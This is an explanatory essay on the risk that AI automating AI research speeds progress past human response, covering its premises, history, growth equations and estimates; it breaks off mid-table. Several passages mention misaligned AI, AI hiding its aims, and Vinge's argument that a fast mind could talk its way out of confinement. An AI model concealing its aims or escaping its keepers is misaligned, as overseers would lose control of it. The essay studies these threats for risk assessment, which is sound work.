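# Fast-onset risk from digital general intelligence, and the objection that it cannot be falsified

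## The claim, its five premises and its history

Fast-onset risk from digital general intelligence is the risk that software able to do the work of human experts leads to a catastrophe before people can respond. AI research is the most important kind of expert work here, because software that can do it can help design its own successors. People who take the risk seriously expect that process to move faster than safety research, law and perhaps human understanding. The idea dates from the early years of computing. For most of its history, people could argue about it only from theory and analogy, but some AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does.

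Digital general intelligence means software that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Most of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its designers did not intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious.

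Onset is fast when severe, possibly irreversible harm follows the first digital general intelligence sooner than institutions can notice and respond. The definition sets no fixed number of days. A harm that takes two years to unfold has a fast onset if the law that would have prevented it takes three years to pass, but one that would unfold in a week does not if an operator can shut the system down within an hour of the first alarm.

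An intelligence explosion is a related but separate idea. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The term describes progress in AI, whereas fast onset describes the arrival of harm, so an intelligence explosion could in principle happen without hurting anyone.

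### Soon, fast and likely

Three claims can each be true without the others, though people often confuse them: that digital general intelligence will come soon, that its consequences will come fast once it exists, and that catastrophe is likely. One researcher may expect digital general intelligence in fifty years and still think the months after its arrival will be chaotic. Another may expect it in 2028 but think that factories, clinical trials and parliaments will slow its effects so that they take decades. The statistician I. J. Good, who named the intelligence explosion, expected it both soon and fast, and thought it would probably help humanity survive.

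The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A missed forecast of the date is not evidence against the claim about speed, and rapid progress in AI does not by itself make catastrophe likely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI might come to improve itself recursively, with each system building a better one, but disagreed about when.

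### The argument in five steps

The case for fast-onset risk breaks down into five premises:

1. People will build AI that can do expert AI research.
2. Using that AI will greatly speed up AI progress.
3. The resulting systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
4. Some of them would do so, through misalignment or misuse.
5. People could not respond in time.

If premise 1 fails, AI remains an assistant and human researchers still set the pace of AI research. Existing dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, would remain, but no feedback loop would amplify them. Premise 1 can hold without digital general intelligence, since a system might be expert at AI research and mediocre at law or surgery. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and takes place inside the companies that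 know most about automating it. The acceleration could therefore begin before anyone has built a digital general intelligence.

If premise 2 fails instead, AI can do the research, but progress continues at about its present rate because new ideas get harder to find or experiments take too long. Dangerous systems might still arrive, but only after a series of slightly less dangerous ones that people could learn from. Fast onset remains possible even then. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, at running costs like those of today's systems, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. A workforce of that size could appear without any further improvement in the software, and its owner could put it to work on weapons or cyberattacks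 instead of AI research.

Without premise 3, the acceleration would be a large economic event. Jobs would be lost and power would shift, but societies could recover. Physical constraints give some reason to expect this outcome. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

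If premise 4 fails, systems capable of causing a catastrophe exist but none of them causes one. Premise 4 covers two separate dangers, so a critic has to answer both. Perfectly obedient AI would rule out misalignment, but an owner could still order it to seize power. A system with aims of its own could cause a catastrophe even if every owner meant well.

Premise 5 is the one that makes the risk "fast". If it is false, people will notice the harm once it begins and stop it, as they have with many other technologies. The economist Robin Hanson starts from this expectation, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that for most problems one should wait until they appear in substantial form before working on them. He allows exceptions, and thinks the case for early work on AI rests mostly on arguments that AI is one. The philosopher Toby Ord makes such an argument in *The Dynamics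 of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He writes that AI that improves AI would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction, because safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding would lag behind. Larger jumps in ability between releases would also remove society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of five conditional probabilities. Someone who gives every step 80 per cent arrives at about 33 per cent, while someone who gives every step 50 per cent arrives at about 3 per cent. These illustrative figures show that two people with moderately different views of each step can differ by a factor of ten on the conclusion. A person can also find every premise more likely than not and still think the catastrophe improbable.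 However, the product can understate the risk of disaster because it leaves out routes that skip a step, such as the sudden workforce, which does not require premise 2.

### From Good to Christiano

Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), traces the worry to Alan Turing. In 1951, Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and he expected them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism in 1959 and named it in 1965.

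Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This argument combines premises 1 and 2, and "unquestionably" is too strong, because better designers make faster progress only if the design problems do not get harder at the same rate. Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He mentioned that the human race might become redundant, but did not explore what would happen if the condition failed. In his opening sentence, he claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early.

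Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. That counts against his judgment of timing, and perhaps against confident forecasts in general, but it isn't evidence about what such a machine would do.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned Good's speculation into a warning. At a NASA symposium in March 1993, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also gave reasons for premises 3 to 5 that Good had not. He considered human extinction a possible outcome. He argued that confinement would fail because a mind running a million times faster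 than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise advice that would also free it. Prohibition would fail too, he argued, because any country that banned the technology would hand the advantage to another. He also thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it.

Vinge also expected that if he was wrong, either because machine intelligence was impossible or because the brain's computing power far exceeded the usual estimates, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Few later writers on the subject have tried to say as plainly what evidence would count against their views.

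The most detailed early dispute took place in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, LessWrong's guide to the exchange, uses Yudkowsky's word "foom" for a sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, expected a leap that was both fast, meaning weeks or hours, and local, meaning that a single AI would pull far ahead of everything else. His main reason was that an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, creating a feedback loop, whereas human researchers improve their tools and knowledge but not the workings of their own brains. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, added that such a process should either die out or explode, and that it would take an unlikely coincidence for it to proceed at a pace comfortable for humans.

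A commenter on that post objected that if nobody can calculate the course of the explosion, nobody can say that it might take a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is valid, but he assumed that the range of human-paced outcomes is narrow, which was the point in dispute.

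Hanson accepted that growth could jump, pointing to three sudden increases in the growth rate over human history, but he expected any further jump to be worldwide rather than confined to one machine. He objected to the method of arguing from a model in which growth feeds on itself, because almost anyone can write one down, and start-up companies do so constantly, yet very few things ever grow that way. Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, later compared a mind to a city, which works well because many people have got a great many details right. No theory of cities will suddenly make one vastly better than the rest, and he expected minds to improve in the same piecemeal way.

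An exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson bears on premise 5. Yudkowsky had written that his argument did not depend on the leap taking only a week, and that a leap lasting two years would still support it. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". Premise 5 therefore depends on when outsiders find out as well as on the speed of the process.

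The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He sorted possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by length: minutes to days, months to years, or decades to centuries. He argued that a quick transition is more likely to give one project a lead in power that nobody else can close.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known modern case for a gradual transition in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI with an overwhelming advantage, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful, so the economy will change visibly beforehand. He called a transition slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even Christiano's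 slow transition would be the fastest economic change on record. If he is right, people will have some warning, which weakens premise 5, but only a few years of it at most. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

### The argument inside the field

Until recently most people who made this case worked outside the main institutions of AI research. The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They argue from preliminary evidence that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible, meaning one that comes from better algorithms, data and code without additional hardware. They also say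 that productivity gains from automated AI research have not yet reached the level needed to start one. Their standing makes the subject hard to dismiss as science fiction, though it does not make the premises true.

Interviews by Field and colleagues provide similar but limited evidence. Of the 25 researchers they interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was small and partly self-selected. The team invited 182 people, some because they had already published on the subject. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

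### The objection and the reply

Some sceptics reject the whole style of reasoning. A reviewer of the book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate at the economics site Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that the transition would be gradual, but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all. The reviewer's reason was that we learn more about the world from observation than from imagination.

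In its current form, the objection is that no observation before the catastrophe could count against the claim, because believers can always answer that an AI that seems harmless is not yet capable enough or is hiding its aims. Critics say that a claim that fits every possible observation is unscientific and should not guide policy.

Defenders reply that several of the premises have consequences people can check now, such as whether AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. They add that refusing to consider a danger until someone can test it directly is a poor way to assess a technology, especially when the only conclusive test would be the disaster itself.

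## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement

Premise 2 is that AI able to do expert AI research would greatly speed up AI progress. Part of the speed-up would come at once, as it does when a company hires more researchers. The rest would come from feedback, as the digital researchers produce better AI, which then does the next piece of research, and so on. The immediate gain depends on how many digital researchers a company can run and how well they work together. The feedback also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

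### The automated workforce

Running a copy of an AI system takes far less computing power than training the system. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the hardware needed to train a leading system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once, each writing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. But human experts take decades to educate, and each one has to start from the beginning. Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of AI, wrote in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next would be cheap, because its owner could copy one machine's memory into another.

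Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Besides copying, the important ones for research are speed and shared learning. A digital researcher with enough hardware can think many times faster than a person, and each copy can share what it learns with all the others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that new copies can start with the same knowledge and notes as the old ones, so they need no onboarding. Presumably they also won't leave to found a competitor. But copies share blind spots too, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

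How large could such a workforce be? The estimate of "at least millions" by Chan and colleagues rests on a single division. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. So:

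10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million. Chan and colleagues think the number of tokens in a researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation assumes that an expert-level system will cost about as much to run as today's systems, that eight hours of its output is worth a day of a top researcher's work, and that the company uses all of this hardware for research and none for its customers. The last assumption matters least, since a tenth of the hardware would still run the equivalent of 2 million researchers.

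Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gave a median estimate of 7 million workers in October 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. The interval is wide because nobody knows how to convert tokens into human work. Assuming that people think at 380 words a minute gives 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000. Even that is ten times the number of people who work at the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10,000.

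The weakest assumption is about how much computing each copy needs. Today's systems often do better when they think for longer, so the first one to match a human expert may need a great deal of computing for each answer. Forethought's report considers a system that needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand people, no more than the existing human workforce. Eth and Davidson expect the computing needed to fall soon afterwards, since reducing it is part of AI research. The large AI workforce could therefore arrive some time after the first system that matches an expert, giving people some warning.

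Twenty million researchers would be about 2,000 times the current staff of the leading companies, but they would not make progress 2,000 times faster. Many would duplicate each other's work, and some steps have to happen in order. Trammell imagines a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. Today's engineers could not do it, however many there were, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

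### The growth equation

Forethought's report explains the feedback with an invented example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows.

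If the next doubling takes three papers instead of six, and the requirement keeps rising by half each time, two researchers write the three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so doublings get faster as long as the number of papers required grows by less than a factor of two each time. All the doublings together take eight months, at which point the example gives infinitely many researchers and is clearly no longer realistic.

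Economists use a more general form of this reasoning to study innovation. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how much work a system does with a given amount of compute, meaning the hardware and processing that train AI, run it and test research ideas.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time.
- E is the amount of research labour, counted in equivalent human researchers.
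- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. Doubling E multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if λ is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

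As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware runs twice as many researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives:

dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportion by which software improves per unit of time:

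(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and the software improves exponentially.

The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. In plain terms, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

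Good's argument left out the threshold at 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion, and is not strictly necessary for one. In their model, an AI that does only part of the research adds to the feedback, and acceleration begins once the combined feedback is strong enough.

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates for three areas of AI research. These give an r of about 1.39. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the time in which software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training. The calculation then goes as follows:

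1. λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76 per cent, as long. The doublings last 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5.
4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

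At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The equation reaches infinity only two months later.

Progress slows down if r is low enough. For one of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for r extends down to 0.727. At that value, with λ still at 1.40, β is about 1.93 and λ − β is about −0.53, so each doubling takes about 1.44 times as long as the one before. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which r is again 1.39 but λ is only 0.60.

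| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 1.40, β = 1.93 | λ = 0.60, β = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.39 | 0.727 | 1.39 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 144% | 89% |
| Time until software is 8 times better | 10.5 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| Time until software is 512 times better | 17 months | 22 years | 27 months |
| Growth rate at that point compared with the start | 11 times | 1/27 | 2.8 times |

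The effects of small differences in r become large only after several doublings. The first eightfold improvement takes about twice as long with the low r as with the high one, but the 512-fold improvement takes 22 years with the low r and 17 months with the high one.

Progress can still be fast at first when r is below 1. In one case in Forethought's report, r is 0.7 and the large new workforce has already cut the time for the first doubling to one month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Software still becomes about 30 times better within a year, which could do a lot of damage before progress fizzles out.

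The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates is determined by the difference between λ and β. The last column of the table shows that with λ at 0.60, the growth rate takes about 37 months to rise tenfold, more than twice as long as in the published example, although r is the same.

The published value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that doing so at most doubles the pace. Solomonoff gave one reason why digital researchers might exceed that limit. Human scientists can exchange ideas only through language, which limits how much they can share, but the parts of one large machine would have full access to each other's work, so doubling the machine's size could more than double its output.

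Taken literally, though, the figure gives absurd results. If the workforce suddenly grew 2,000-fold, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 42,000 times faster on the first day, and a λ of 0.60 would make it about 96 times faster. Chan and colleagues' example avoids the problem by starting from today's pace, which leaves out the jump. They concede that researchers have checked such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year, and that the equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

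Trammell argues that the equation omits a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. Without that limit, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his own model, the limit depends on the tools for dividing up work and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has measured how fast these tools improve.

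The meaning of A is also in some doubt. The step from A to E works best if A measures how efficiently systems run, since halving the cost of running a digital researcher lets a company run twice as many. But the estimates of r come from data on training efficiency. To use them, Chan and colleagues have to assume that gains in capability are worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". If many mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant one, the assumption understates the value of greater ability.

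Ord notes that a model in which only efficiency grows describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He treats it as a rough lower limit, since AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors smarter. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve rapidly at the narrow skills that AI research rewards and much more slowly at everything else. Premise 2 could then be true of AI research while the abilities that matter for premise 3 lagged behind.

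### Rounds of improvement

AI improvement comes in rounds. Researchers find better methods, train a new system with them, and only then set that system to work on the next one. The growth equation instead assumes that improvement is continuous, with every gain going back into research as soon as someone finds it. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He shows that it determines whether growth can ever reach infinity.

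His argument starts from the fact that a system has finite ability after a finite number of rounds of improvement, if each round adds a finite amount. It can therefore become infinitely capable by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then, which requires the rounds to keep getting shorter, and to do so fast enough. If the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows beyond any number of years, so the system never becomes infinitely capable. But if the first round takes one year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds take only two years.

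Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradox about taking infinitely many steps. The other requirement, the boundlessness condition, is that the gains from all the rounds together have no upper limit. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both conditions hold.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose each round multiplies ability by an astronomical and rising factor, but the rounds shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Ability then grows faster than almost any process in nature, yet it is finite on every date. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, so that their total length is finite, even tiny and diminishing gains are enough to make ability infinite by a fixed date, provided that the sum of the gains has no limit. The explosion in Ord's model therefore comes from ever shorter rounds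 rather than ever larger improvements, contrary to what common sense suggests.

Generation time is the length of a round, while doubling time also depends on how much each round improves the system. If each round brings a larger improvement than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the rounds stay the same length. Growth is then faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, which is about the length of some training runs today. That is possible only if one round can bring several doublings, training gets faster, or developers can improve a system without training a new one from scratch.

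Ord illustrates the Zeno condition with a series that he draws from Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and they themselves run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

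The twentieth doubling would take about two minutes, and after four years the speed would be infinite.

In his own version, Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His equations reached infinity in anywhere from less than five years to more than twenty, depending on how much people spent on the machines. He did not believe in the infinity, writing that one in science usually means the equations are breaking down. But he thought it very likely that the artificial scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold before the equations broke down.

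Computer speed no longer reaches infinity in a finite time if every doubling takes at least some minimum time. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because someone has to make the new chips or finish a training run. The first four doublings last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, as before, and every later one also lasts 3 months. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on growth is exponential, by a factor of 16 a year. After five years computers are 512 times as fast as at the start, compared with less than 6 times if doublings had kept taking two years.

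Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. Some loops in AI research take only seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. Others take months, such as designing a better training run, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making process could take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slower ones stand still. This leads him to a sequence of phases that he considers plausible:

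- Phase 0: people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises and progress is faster than exponential.
- Phase 2: AI does all the research, the rounds cannot get any shorter, and progress is exponential again at a machine pace.
- Phase 3: the software approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

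The sequence depends on each round improving the software by about the same proportion. If that proportion rises from round to round, growth stays faster than exponential even after the rounds stop getting shorter.

Ord's result is a reply to critics who reject the intelligence explosion because nothing in the physical world becomes infinite. He doubts that anyone working on the subject believes that anything would. The danger depends on how much progress happens before the ceiling, and how quickly. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged could be dangerous. If people alone would have taken AI along a path A(t), AI-driven research would take it along A(10t), with a decade of progress every year. At that rate, a law that takes three years to pass would come into force after thirty years' worth of progress at the human pace.

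To illustrate the effect of a scientific community a hundred times larger, Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, space rockets, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year. These had come over the preceding century, and he wrote that people had needed years to understand any one of them.

### How fast and how large

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the speed and size of the acceleration. Their simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This raises the amount of thinking that goes into research 900-fold. Compute stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software. The results depend mainly on three uncertain quantities.

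The first is the jump in pace when the new workforce starts. A simple economic model suggests that software progress would become about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate work and compete for the same compute. Making each researcher 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 5.5, because faster researchers still share the compute but do not duplicate work. Davidson and Houlden also drew on surveys of AI researchers. They chose a range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8, partly because earlier and weaker systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

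They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They reduce r slightly each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling, where software can improve no further. In the median case, r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings, and progress starts to slow well before software reaches the ceiling.

The distance to the ceiling is the hardest of the three to estimate. Davidson and Houlden put it at 6 to 16 factors of ten, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They compared the computation needed to train an AI researcher with what a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, then guessed how far learning could improve beyond the brain, for instance with better teaching material or learning rules.

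They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of the runs, AI made more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year, and in about 20 per cent it made more than ten years' worth. It made the same amounts of progress in less than four months in about 40 and 10 per cent of the runs. A year's worth means a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace, half of which came from additional compute. Since compute is fixed in the simulation, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Three years is about the time between GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, and the first version of ChatGPT. The simulated progress starts from systems that already match expert researchers.

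Much of this comes from the initial jump, not the feedback. In the median case, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, which is four times the recent pace of AI progress overall. The feedback then only has to keep progress from slowing too soon. Fitting ten years' worth of progress into one year is harder, because it requires r to stay high and the ceiling to be far away.

Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the model. In one, AI has to spend some of its improvements on shortening the training runs, which barely changes the results. In the other, AI takes over research gradually instead of all at once. The chance of three years' worth of progress in a year then stays at about 60 per cent, but the chance of ten years' worth nearly doubles, to 32 per cent. They nonetheless regard their broad conclusion as unchanged.

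Their estimates fall between the positions of the older debate. A year that brings three to ten years' worth of progress is much slower than the leap of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky expected, but still too fast for most legislatures to respond. Forethought's report rules out thirty years' worth in one year unless AI research finds a radically new approach. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact figures, which depend heavily on guesses about the ceiling. Holding compute fixed probably makes the estimates too low, since companies would keep buying hardware. The simulation also assumes that nobody ever pauses the research to understand a result, check that a new system is safe or take legal advice, which pushes the estimates up.

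## What could slow the process, and what measurements show

AI-driven research will accelerate only if the growing workforce speeds it up more than other factors slow it down. Chan and colleagues describe four frictions: ideas get harder to find, research needs compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take months however many researchers there are. Until recently, the evidence on all four came from economic history and rough estimates of past progress in AI. Some AI companies now also publish figures from their own research departments.

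### Diminishing returns

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips by then took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad relies partly on such findings in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and thinks such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than its supporters have offered. He argues that new ideas become harder to find, that progress faces physical limits, and that one slow step can hold up a whole process. He also argues that adding resources tends to bring less than proportional gains. For example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in computers' chess ratings.

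The chip figures also support a reply. While the number of researchers rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold. Better chips did not create more chip researchers. If each doubling in density had also doubled the workforce, the workforce would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the task, and progress would have sped up. The growth equation describes this situation for AI research, where better software does mean more researchers.

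Thorstad's point about straight lines depends on the scale used. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means a player can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent, whatever level the two start from, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody has a similar conversion for general intelligence, so it is hard for either side to say how much smarter a given improvement would make an AI. Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable, but fast onset doesn't require minds orders of magnitude beyond ours, because a sudden workforce of millions of expert-level copies might be dangerous enough.

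A reliable estimate of r, the returns to research effort, would provide some of the evidence he asks for. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and results by earlier estimates of growth in software efficiency, then calculated which values of r fit both. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold for acceleration.

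The estimates are very uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and the intervals for the other two fields begin below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38. Counting papers also misses research that crosses from one field to another. Today's language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind them. To measure results, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, not a year-by-year record.

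They therefore tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency was tripling every year, OpenAI's compute was growing about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. Compute took up about two thirds of research spending, so it gets two thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate of r is just below the threshold, but OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere. If that outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, the true r is higher.

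Both methods use data from years when compute grew very quickly, and this probably inflates the paper-based estimates. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra hardware, whereas in a software-driven intelligence explosion the hardware stays the same. Ho and Whitfill show that if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and AI multiplies only the remaining third, every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and progress fades.

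That correction assumes that better software gives a company more researchers but no more experiments. If doubling software efficiency also lets the same hardware run twice as many experiments, both inputs grow together and no correction is needed. The dispute about r is therefore largely about what experiments require.

### Compute

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes hardware. Digital researchers with a fixed stock of hardware might end up like a thousand cooks sharing one oven. Economists describe such situations with the CES production function, whose initials stand for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on both inputs, it is:

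Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If K and L both start at 1, Y is also 1. Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves:

Y = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5 the ceiling is 2², so progress can become at most 4 times as fast, however many researchers there are and however well they think. At ρ = −0.1 the ceiling is 2^10, or 1,024 times, and at ρ = 0 there is no ceiling.

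| ρ | Highest possible speed-up | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up with 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
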